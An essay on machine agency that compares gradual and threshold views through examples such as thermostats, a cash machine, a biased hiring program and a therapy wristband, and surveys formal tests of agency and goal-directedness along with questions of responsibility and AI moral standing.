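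### A bank clerk and a cash machine

If a customer wants 500 euros, a bank clerk or a cash machine can hand over five 100-euro notes. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer see no difference between the two at the level of causality, and most customers would not care which one paid out the money.

The difference appears when the customer changes their mind and wants only 300 euros, in small notes. The clerk can put the large notes back and start again, but the machine continues its program because it cannot register the new wish. The clerk can thus act otherwise. She could also explain why she did, which is the third feature on Giddens's list.

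In 2008, Rammert credited the cash machine with more abilities. It checks the customer's identity and credit limit, varies the number of notes, reports misuse and stops if something is wrong. But even a simple cash machine has to refuse money to someone who enters the wrong code, so it uses an if-else rule to select between two given options, paying and refusing. That fits the model's own description of the lowest degree of contingency, so the cash machine should have been on the second level from the start.

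Rammert also argues that handing over the notes is a routine, which the clerk probably carries out without thinking. Citing Kaufmann, he estimates that people act with reflected intentions in only about five per cent of their activities. The exact figure means little, because it depends on whether one counts making breakfast as one activity or twenty. But people do seem to do a great deal by habit, and to begin reflecting mainly when something goes wrong.

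A defender of the threshold view can accept all this. The clerk who counts notes by habit still intends to pay the customer, and she would stop if one of the notes felt wrong. Agency is a capacity, and people keep their capacities when they are not using them, just as a French speaker does not lose her French while speaking English. Even if the clerk and the machine do the same thing on an uneventful day, it does not follow that they have the same agency.

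Rammert's comparison is more useful for describing a particular transaction. A sociologist who wants to know what happened at the counter may learn little from abilities the clerk did not use, and can reasonably say that the clerk and the machine did the same job in much the same way.

### Where feedback, self-activation and coordination fall

One can apply the three levels to the kinds of machine at the top of the five-level scale.

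| System | Causality | Contingency | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Warms the room | Heating on or off | Only in people's descriptions |
| Car stability control | Corrects a skid | Chooses a wheel to brake | Only in people's descriptions |
| Program that books a trip | Buys tickets | Makes and replaces plans | Stored beliefs and intentions guide it |
| Thermometers that average their readings | Settle on a shared value | None, as each follows one fixed formula | Only in people's descriptions |
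| Robots that bid for jobs | Move boxes | Each job can go to any of several robots | Only in people's descriptions |

The thermostat reaches all three levels, but only the bottom of the upper two. It reaches the second because its rule has an if-else structure: if the room is colder than 20°, heat it, and otherwise don't. It reaches the third when somebody says that it wants the room to be warmer, because the model requires only that people use terms like "wants" to control *or* interpret the behaviour. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer probably did not intend this, but they do distinguish feedback from ordinary mechanics. In a purely mechanical system, every movement is fixed in advance, while in a feedback system the result is fixed but the steps towards it are not.

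A threshold theorist will object that the thermostat's two options do not make it able to act otherwise. It would have stayed off if the room had been warmer, but it could not have stayed off at the room's actual temperature. Fritz and colleagues describe a conviction that people are fundamentally free when they decide to act, and a machine with a fixed rule has no such freedom. The gradual view avoids the old dispute over whether people have this freedom by asking only how many responses a system has and where they come from, but it uses "could have acted otherwise" in a weaker sense than its critics do.

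The two rankings also order the systems differently. The thermometers coordinate themselves, which puts them at the top of the five-level scale, but they have less contingency than the travel program, which is one level lower. A system can have coordination without the ability to choose, and vice versa.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer argue that a group of software agents can gain contingency from the way its members interact. Each agent may have unambiguous instructions, but how and in what order the agents carry them out remains open, which makes the group's behaviour harder to predict. Unpredictability isn't enough for agency, though, since the path of a ball in a pinball machine is also hard to predict and the ball makes no choices. The case for agency is stronger with the robots, because the robot that announces a job selects among the bids.

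### Crediting a thermostat with agency

The lower end of the third level raises the question of whether saying that a machine has agency states a fact about it or is only a useful way to describe it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. Suppose a room is at 18° and its thermostat is set to 20°. From the physical stance, one works out that a metal strip inside the thermostat has bent as it cooled and will close a contact. From the design stance, one relies on what thermostats are built to do and ignores the strip. From the intentional stance, one treats the thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20° and believing that it is colder. All three lead to the prediction that the heating will come on.

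Dennett held that predictive success justifies the intentional stance, and he was willing to take it towards thermostats. But the stance helps us predict a thermostat only slightly more than it helps us predict a light switch, whereas it makes the travel program much easier to predict. Its benefit therefore comes in degrees, which fits the gradual view quite well.

Realists think an attribution of agency should be true as well as useful. Suppose a child uses a remote control to make a toy car flee from a dog. "The car wants to get away from the dog" predicts the car's movements well, but the wish is the child's. A defender of Dennett can answer that the prediction will fail once the child puts down the remote control, so the better prediction includes the child. This is a good answer, but it relies on how the car and the child are connected, which is the kind of fact realists were asking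 for.

Realists disagree about whether a thermostat has agency because they disagree about which fact makes something an agent. The thermostat arguably has real agency if an agent needs only a representation of the world, a goal and the ability to act on both. It has none if an agent must be able to learn, as Patrick Butlin requires, or have a stake in its own survival, as Hans Jonas thought.

As a third answer, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer argue that people's agency also depends on attribution. They argue that people once credited gods with full agency and only much later credited every ordinary adult with it. Lawmakers extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies. Until a reform in the 1970s, German criminal law did not recognise that a mental illness without a physical cause could remove criminal responsibility. Over time, people can become so used to such conventions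 that they take them for observable properties. On this account, someone who claims to observe agency in a machine is applying a settled convention to a new case.

The history shows that people have changed their minds about who acts and who is responsible, but a realist can explain the German reform as the correction of a mistake. The illnesses had presumably impaired people's control over their behaviour before the law recognised it, which was a good reason to change the law. If agency were only a matter of convention, it would be hard to say what the old law had got wrong.

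Rammert applies a similar idea to a single wink. One person's eye twitches, a second person winks back, and the first laughs. Together, the three acts make the twitch part of a flirtation. If both people had looked away in embarrassment, it would have counted as a nervous tic. This plausibly explains how other people come to understand the movement. However, the first person may have had a tic and laughed only out of politeness. The second person would then have misunderstood whether the first intended to wink, and that intention was either there or not, regardless of how the two reacted afterwards.

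### Who is responsible for a biased program?

The choice of description matters more when a machine does harm. Amazon developed a program to rate job applicants, but it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon eventually shut it down. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when such a system harms people: the system itself, its users, their managers, the organisation, the data scientists, the suppliers of the training data, the software engineers, and the developers of the underlying algorithm.

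The philosopher Luciano Floridi would call the program a moral agent because it responds to input, works by itself and adapts, and its results can be morally good or bad. He calls it "accountable", meaning that people may modify, disconnect or delete it, but not responsible, because responsibility requires intention.

Fritz and colleagues reply that people can switch off a harmful program without calling it a moral agent. Avalanches and falling roof tiles also cause suffering, and nobody calls them moral. They conclude that the term "moral agent" is empty without responsibility, and they fear that using it for programs could excuse the people who are responsible. This suggests an argument for the threshold view in general:

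1. If something is an agent, it can be responsible for what it does.
2. Nothing can be responsible unless it understands what it is doing and can decide against it for a reason.
3. Machines cannot do this.
4. Therefore, machines are not agents.

The third premise is hard to dispute for thermostats but more controversial for language-model agents, which can state reasons against a request and sometimes refuse it. People disagree about whether doing so involves any understanding.

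The first premise is the weakest. A two-year-old who throws her cup on the floor to see it bounce does so on purpose, but nobody holds her morally responsible. The same is true of a dog that digs up a flower bed to reach a bone. If the child and the dog act, something can be an agent without being responsible, and the argument supports a threshold only for responsibility.

Fritz and colleagues make a persuasive case against calling computers "moral agents", but a less persuasive one against calling them "agents". They recommend distinguishing computational behaviour from agency and suggest words such as "factor" or "cause" for what a computer contributes. These words avoid some confusion, but they could also describe a falling roof tile. Someone supervising a program needs to know how it differs from a roof tile, and degrees of contingency describe part of that difference.

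Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio offer a compromise. They distinguish the causal agency of things, the intentional agency of people, and the "triadic" agency of users, designers and artefacts together. In the recruitment case, the personnel department wants to select applicants efficiently, the designers build a program for this, and the program rates the résumés. Only the people can be responsible, but we cannot tell how responsible each of them is without examining what the program did. Fritz and colleagues consider this almost right, and object mainly to calling all three "agency".

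### A boy and his wristband

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, doubt that one can separate the human and technical contributions so neatly. They discuss a case that condenses observations from research on psychotherapy for children. A boy they call Noah learned to wash his hands carefully when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Within two years the precaution had become a compulsion, and three years later he began therapy. His therapists now offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance. When it registers rising stress, it gently signals him so that he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over.

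Johnson and Verdicchio argue that AI is computational and intentions are not. Kropp and Renner object that people often behave automatically too. Their example is Noah, a boy who first washed his hands for a reason and later could not fully control it. His wristband is meant to help him make conscious decisions again. It may begin with fixed thresholds and later adjust them through machine learning, so the device may become less automatic, whereas Noah's behaviour has become more so. Kropp and Renner use the term "co-agency" for the way the boy, his therapists and the wristband jointly produce what happens.

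They conclude that responsibility arises from the relations between actors rather than belonging to each actor separately. Yet they hold that people cannot readily delegate responsibility to AI components. One reason they give is that humans can deliberately change technology, whereas technology cannot change itself. This is hard to reconcile with a wristband that adjusts its own thresholds. Their better reason is that people, not AIs, authorise the use of AI.

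Suppose an engineer has calibrated the sensors badly, and the wristband signals stress whenever Noah plays football. His parents can ask the engineer how she tested it, the therapists why they relied on it, and the clinic why it approved the study. Co-agency helps explain why no single person caused the problem, but we can still divide the responsibility among the engineer, the therapists and the clinic.

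Kropp and Renner recognise the danger that everyone in such a network will assume somebody else is responsible. They propose seven guidelines, including that the technology should remain open to revision and that therapists should be able to judge a patient's progress without the sensor data. They do not claim to have settled how to organise responsibility.

### A threshold within a scale

Responsibility can have a threshold even if agency comes in degrees. Children gradually become better at understanding the consequences of what they do, but legal systems set an age at which criminal responsibility begins. The exact age is partly arbitrary, since a child changes little on a birthday. Setting an age can still be reasonable, because a court has to decide whether to convict.

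However, responsibility depends on the ability to understand reasons, including moral ones, and to act on them, not on the total amount of agency. A speed bump affects traffic for longer than a shout, and a chess program can compare far more moves than a human player, but neither is closer to being responsible as a result. A machine could improve greatly in other respects without coming nearer to the threshold for responsibility.

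Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's third level comes closest to describing the relevant ability, but it is too broad to mark the threshold for responsibility. It includes systems whose intentions exist only in other people's descriptions, as well as the travel program, which has stored intentions but cannot consider whether acting on them would be wrong.

A threshold theorist might say that the line is natural, not just a legal convenience. Water warms gradually but boils at a definite temperature, and a system that gradually gains abilities might likewise begin to understand reasons at a definite point. Even then, systems below that point would differ in how flexibly they respond and how much they control what happens. A theorist who refused to call these differences degrees of agency would still need to describe them.

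### Whether agency gives a machine moral standing

Something has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. This is different from responsibility, since a newborn baby has moral standing but is responsible for nothing. A threshold for responsibility therefore does not determine which machines, if any, people ought to treat with consideration.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, considers two possible grounds for the moral standing of AI systems, consciousness and what they call robust agency. Robust agency requires more than reacting to surroundings or pursuing a fixed target. A system might have it if it sets and pursues goals through states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. More demanding versions also require the system to reflect on those states or assess them rationally.

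The argument from robust agency combines a moral premise, that robust agency is enough for moral standing, with a factual premise, that some AI systems may soon have features that are enough for robust agency. Long, Sebo and colleagues think the possibility of AI moral standing is realistic enough for AI companies to start assessing their systems and preparing policies, though they do not claim that either premise is certain.

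The moral premise is the more doubtful of the two. Many people think a being has moral standing only if it can feel, because otherwise nothing that happens to it can be good or bad from its own point of view. If that is right, blocking the plans of an unfeeling machine might inconvenience its owner but would not wrong the machine. Others will answer that a being which reflects on its goals and cares about achieving them has interests even if it feels no pleasure or pain. But it isn't obvious that something could care in the relevant sense without feeling anything.

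The factual premise also requires realism about agency. The usefulness of the intentional stance depends on what an observer already knows about a system, but whether people can wrong the system should not depend on the observer. People can therefore credit a thermostat with a little agency because the description is convenient, without having any reason to think they owe it anything.

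## Ranking machines by levels, dimensions and formal tests

Rammert's five levels may not rank machines on a single scale the way height ranks people. Any two people can be compared by height, because either one is taller or both are equally tall. But each of the top three levels adds a different feature: feedback, self-activation or coordination. If a machine can have one of these features without the others, there may be no answer to which of two machines has more agency.

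### Eight combinations of three features

One can test the scale by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each of the three features. Does a measured gap between the actual and the target state change what the machine does? Does it start actions without a command for them? Do several units coordinate their actions through local exchange, without a central controller? There are eight possible combinations of answers, and devices exist for each.

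| Feedback | Self-activation | Coordination | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Hammer |
| Yes | No | No | Anti-lock brake |
| No | Yes | No | Sprinkler on a timer |
| No | No | Yes | Smart speakers that settle which one answers |
| Yes | Yes | No | Thermostat |
| Yes | No | Yes | Lifting columns that keep a bus level |
| No | Yes | Yes | Radio sensors that avoid talking over each other |
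| Yes | Yes | Yes | Swarm of Kilobots |

An anti-lock brake measures whether a wheel is about to lock and eases the brake pressure, but only while the driver is pressing the pedal. Smart speakers do nothing until someone speaks a command. If several of them pick it up, they compare how clearly each one received it, and only one answers. They compare once and correct nothing afterwards, so they coordinate without feedback or initiative.

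The lifting columns move only while a mechanic holds down a button, and each one slows when it gets ahead of the others. If a central computer compared the heights, the columns would not be coordinating themselves. The radio sensors wake up on a timer, check whether another sensor is transmitting and send their readings when the channel is free, but they never check whether a reading arrived.

Some of these answers depend on how one defines the features. "Self-activation" in the table means only that a machine starts itself. If it meant that a machine sets its own subgoals, the answer for the sprinkler, the thermostat, the radio sensors and the Kilobots would no longer be "yes", and those rows would need other devices.

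### Why the features give only a partial order

A cautious rule is that one machine ranks above another if it has all of the other's features and at least one more. The thermostat then ranks above both the sprinkler and the anti-lock brake. But neither the sprinkler nor the brake ranks above the other, and they aren't equal either, because each has a feature the other lacks. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order.

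The eight devices form 28 pairs, and the rule ranks 19 of them. The other nine include every pair of devices with the same number of features. They also include pairs such as the speakers and the thermostat, where the thermostat has more features but lacks the one the speakers have.

If each of Rammert's upper levels includes the features of the levels below, his scale runs from the hammer through the anti-lock brake and the thermostat to the Kilobots. This is one of six routes from the top row of the table to the bottom row, and it leaves out the other four devices. Rammert could place those devices by their highest feature, in which case the speakers would count as co-operative and rank above the thermostat. But this assumes that coordination outweighs feedback and self-activation together, which nothing about the three features implies.

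Ranking the remaining pairs requires a judgement about how much each feature matters. The simplest is that they all matter equally, which makes the sprinkler, the brake and the speakers tie. If coordination is worth 4 points, self-activation 2 and feedback 1, there are no ties, and the speakers beat the thermostat by 4 to 3. If coordination and feedback swap points, the thermostat wins by 6 to 1. Someone who wants to know which machines may surprise a bystander has a reason to give self-activation the most points, while someone worried about uncorrected errors has a reason to favour feedback.

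Ferreira proposes a score of this kind for AI assistants. An evaluator rates each element of agency as present (1), partial (½) or absent (0) and takes a weighted average. Ferreira also sets a minimum, under which a system with no trace of perception, intent, constraint, feedback or a sense of what matters in the situation is not an agent, however well it does otherwise. The method combines a threshold with degrees above it, but the evaluator still has to choose the weights.

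Adding features to the description of the machines usually makes the problem worse, because it becomes more likely that each machine in a pair is ahead in some respect. With two yes-or-no features, the cautious rule ranks five of the six pairs of combinations. With three it ranks 19 of 28 (68%), and with four only 65 of 120 (54%).

### Criteria that depend on the level of description

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed three criteria for agents. These partly resemble the features in the table but do not include coordination. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its state without an outside stimulus, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

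They hold that one can apply these criteria only at a chosen "level of abstraction", the set of variables that the observer takes into account. Ashby's homeostat counts as adaptable if the observer sees only its magnets, but not if the observer also sees the switches, because one fixed rule then covers the whole machine. Both descriptions are correct, and stating the level removes the apparent contradiction. Because the result depends on the level, a ranking can go wrong if it describes one machine from the outside and another by its circuit diagram.

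### A middle step between minimal and human agency

In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) complains, as Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer do, that strict concepts of agency exclude every machine and loose ones include them all. He proposes a scale with distinct steps, from the minimal agency of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde at the bottom to intentional action at the top. Longin thinks all types of AI systems reach the bottom step because their programs give them goals, although Barandiaran et al. require an agent's norms to come from the agent itself.

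Longin suggests a minimal theory of mind as a step in between. Psychologists use this idea to explain how young children and apes keep track of what others are doing. Suppose a woman puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and someone else moves them to a shelf. A robot with a minimal theory of mind would record her goal and where she last encountered the keys, and would predict that she will look in the drawer. It would not need a concept of belief to do this. Longin, writing before the current language-model agents existed, concludes that few systems qualify. Even belief-desire-intention programs fall short, because they record the state of the world without attributing goals to the things they observe.

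This test is definite enough for an engineer to carry out, but it is not clear why it should be a test of agency in general. A robot that explores a cave alone for a month has nobody whose goals it could track. The middle steps of Longin's scale may also not form a single order. He mentions animal agency as another possible step, which requires a body and some form of subjectivity. A program without a body might be able to predict where the woman will look, while an animal with a body and a point of view might not, and then neither would rank above the other.

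### Ranking by influence

One can also judge a machine's agency by how much it influences what people and machines do together, rather than by its abilities. In a hospital, a participant can influence a patient's treatment by deciding its purpose, collecting or evaluating data, or carrying out the procedure. Designers and regulators influence it indirectly. Agency in this sense exists at several levels at once, since a scanner can influence a doctor, the scanner and doctor together can influence a surgeon, and the hospital as a whole can influence other hospitals.

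On this approach, a diagnostic program that a doctor always follows may have more agency than the doctor, even if the doctor signs every decision. If another doctor ignores the program's advice, the same program has almost none. This ranking can help a hospital decide whose work to check. But it ranks participants in a particular activity, so a machine's position can change without any change in the machine.

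### A profile with four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions so that regulators can match supervision to the kind of agent.

- Autonomy is how far a system works without outside direction, from none to full autonomy over all its tasks.
- Efficacy combines how much a system can change with where it acts. The environment can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", which means that people have to carry out what the system suggests.
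- Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the system pursues directly to many subgoals that it must balance, and finally to goals it generates itself.
- Generality runs from one specific task to everything people can do with their minds.

The first three rows of the table apply these definitions to machines that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not discuss. The other rows give the scores they assigned.

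| Machine | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Car stability control | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Swarm of Kilobots | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Language-model agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The thermostat and the stability system each automate one task and pursue one goal directly. Both have a small effect on a physical environment, which is level 3 for efficacy. The swarm finds positions, moves and stops by itself for twelve hours, but it relies on people for the shape and the starting point, so it fits the definition of level 3 for autonomy. Its one goal takes a long sequence of actions to reach. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and an agent from 2026 would probably score higher, at least in generality.

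Thermostats and stability control have the same profile, although Rammert puts stability control on a higher level. This supports the view that they are the same kind of machine and differ mainly in how they affect their users. Coordination isn't one of the four dimensions, so a single robot that built the star alone, or a group under a central computer, would get the same scores as the swarm. Anyone who thinks coordination adds agency would need to add a fifth dimension for it.

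The language-model agent scores at least as high as the swarm on every dimension, and the swarm at least as high as the thermostat, so these three have a clear order. But the driverless car scores higher than the language-model agent on autonomy and efficacy and lower on generality. The thermostat scores higher than AlphaGo on efficacy, because it acts on a real room and AlphaGo only on a simulated board. Adding up the scores gives the car 14 and the language-model agent 13. If generality counts double, they tie at 16, and if it counts triple, the language-model agent leads by 19 to 18. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid having to choose weights by presenting profiles instead of totals.

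The scores on the separate dimensions are less precise than they look. AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy because it chooses its moves without oversight and needs people mainly to start and end the game. By the same reasoning, a thermostat that heats a house all winter could get a 3, even though it performs "a single automated task", which is the definition of level 1. Writers also use the word "autonomy" differently. Ferreira would class a driverless car as a delegated system if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives by itself.

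Other dimensions can produce a different order. Miehling and colleagues rate systems by how they generate actions, represent the results and adapt. They rate a language model equal to an advanced robotic gripper on the first dimension and lower on the other two. In their view, the language model has only learned correlations between prompts and responses, while the gripper models what its grasp does to an object and updates its own parameters after a failure. The gripper therefore has more agency on these criteria, though it would rank far below a language model in generality.

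### Is it easier to describe as an agent or as a device?

Some researchers have tried to replace ratings with mathematical tests. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from Dennett's idea that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by their goals. They describe a device by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues. An observer who initially considers both equally likely can then use Bayes' rule:

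P(agent | behaviour) = A/(A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over possible goals. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over possible rules.

They tested the formula in a small simulated world with walls and four coloured balloons. An experimenter moved a triangle around, and the program had to judge whether the triangle was an agent heading for a balloon or a device that reacted to whatever was in front of it. They reported the results on a logarithmic scale, where a lower number means that an explanation predicted the moves better.

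| Path | Device explanation | Agent explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Probably device |

For the straight path to the balloon, the difference was 6.85, so the agent explanation was e^6.85, or about 940, times as likely as the device explanation. The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon was so hard to reach that the agent explanation still fit the path better. Neither explanation fit the random moves well, and the probability of an agent was 8%.

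In a further trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and turned towards another before reaching it. When the program allowed agents to change goals, the agent explanation won clearly, scoring 30.3 against 64.5 for the device explanation (lower is better). When each agent had to keep a single goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1 and the device explanation won. The triangle's path was the same in both cases, and the verdict changed because the observer assumed something different about how agents behave.

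Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple descriptions of it. By contrast, it is far easier to say that AlphaGo wants to win than to list all the numbers in its network, even for a version that reacts to each position without searching ahead.

This probability measures how sure the observer is that a system is an agent, not how much of an agent it is, and it usually rises as the observer watches for longer. A system with a probability of 99.9% need not be more of an agent than one with 90%, just as a doctor can be surer that one patient has flu without thinking that patient is more ill.

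### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. By this test, a stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper objects that the method of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system does, might lead an observer to conclude that the stone has the goal of stopping the water.

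Their example is a mouse between two squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended to go only 75% of the time and slips the other way in the remaining cases. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose that the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. Trying to go left now succeeds with probability 0.7. A mouse that learns about the change and starts aiming left has passed the test. One that keeps aiming right has failed, although both behaved identically on the old ice.

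Kenton and colleagues turn this idea into procedures for finding agents by experiment. The experimenter changes how one part of a system affects another and checks which other parts adjust their rules in response. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the procedures correctly identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will switch the cooler on in a cold room and make the room colder. The thermostat and its design process together pass, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler. A trained program that no longer learns also fails, while the training process passes. Butlin reaches the opposite verdict on such a program because he thinks past learning is enough. The homeostat seems to pass, since it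 finds new settings after someone reverses a connection.

This is probably the best of the tests for separating a system that pursues a result from one that merely produces it. But it only gives a yes or no answer, so it cannot rank two agents or two non-agents. It can also be hard to apply, because the tester has to make sure that the system could have detected the change. Otherwise, a failure may be due to missing information rather than a lack of agency.

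### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted to measure goal-directedness by degree. They also objected that Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* presents their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is how much a goal improves predictions of a system's behaviour over random guessing.

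Predicting a system's behaviour from a goal requires knowing how competently the system pursues it. For every possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and that level. They then use the level that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can smell it goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction from the goal of getting cheese is that the mouse will go towards it with probability 0.8. One scores predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened:

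0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives each direction a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for random behaviour and for any goal the system cannot affect. Doubling all the values attached to a goal does not change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because one can use the cheese to predict its movements just as well. If the goal is unknown, one can search a whole class of possible goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. They suggest doing this for a program that recommends content and may be trying to change its users' preferences. They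 have tested their algorithms only in small-scale experiments.

The same calculation works for a thermostat. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the goal is to heat only when it is too cold. A working thermostat always does this, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. This is the highest possible score for the decision it makes, even though it is a simple controller. A thermostat stuck in the "on" position is right only half the time. Assuming it has this goal predicts its behavior no better than guessing, so it scores 0.

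The maximum score rises with the number of options and decisions, so a perfect thermostat does not tie with every other perfect performer. One perfect choice among a thousand options can score ln 1000, or 6.9, about the same as ten perfect choices between two options. But a thermostat can also raise its total by making more decisions. Dividing each score by its maximum would correct for this, but then the working thermostat would tie with a perfect chess program at 100%. The measure is useful for comparing two systems that face the same decision, such as the two mice, and much less useful for ranking machines that do different things.

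### Agency relative to a reference frame

These tests classify the same thermostat differently, placing it variously on the borderline, outside the class of agents and at the top of a scale. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, which consists of four commitments the observer has to make first.

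1. A boundary separates the system from its surroundings. One can draw it around the thermostat alone or include the heater, and Kenton and colleagues get a different verdict if they include the designers.
2. A set of causal variables determines whether the system is the source of its actions. One modeller may find an agent where another, who describes the same events with different variables, finds none.
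3. A principle separates meaningful goals from trivial ones. Without it, a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or even of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
4. A standard determines which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A thermostat adapts if switching from "off" to "on" counts, but not if it has to change its rule.

They take the conditions behind this list mainly from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that each one depends on an arbitrary choice. Since a system needs all four properties to be an agent, agency depends on these choices too. They expect the conclusion to hold for other definitions of agency. The argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

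The 2009 conditions seem to contradict this view. As Longin explains them, an agent's boundary must not depend on an observer. An observer is also an individual, so a second observer would have to draw the first one's boundary, and so on without end. Bacteria lend this some support, since a bacterium makes its own membrane whether or not anyone is watching. However, Abel and colleagues can answer that their claim is about how people measure agency, not how individuals come to exist. The regress arises only if nothing can be an individual until someone has drawn its boundary.

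Abel and colleagues are less convincing when they call the choices arbitrary, because a verdict can depend on a choice for which there are good reasons. The thermostat stuck in the "on" position scores 0 for the goal of a comfortable room but 0.69 for the goal of keeping the heating on. In a frame that allows the second goal, the broken thermostat is as goal-directed as the working one. But everything we could predict from this goal, we could predict equally well from knowing that the switch is stuck, which is a good reason to reject the frame. Abel and colleagues mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as a possible way to choose frames, though they consider it an open question which principles are defensible.

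Physics also has a rule for converting between frames of reference, which measures of machine agency still lack. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track. Physicists can convert one speed into the other, so people who use different frames can check that they agree. Nobody has a similar rule for working out from a thermostat's 0.69 whether it would adapt to a new heater.

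If agency depends on a frame, the claim "the swarm has more agency than the thermostat" is incomplete unless it specifies the frame. A ranking can still be informative if it holds in every frame that someone would defend. Such rankings will again be partial, because two machines can change places between frames just as they can between dimensions. Within one frame, the same choices must also apply to every machine. Someone who counts the engineers as part of the thermostat must count the programmers as part of the swarm.
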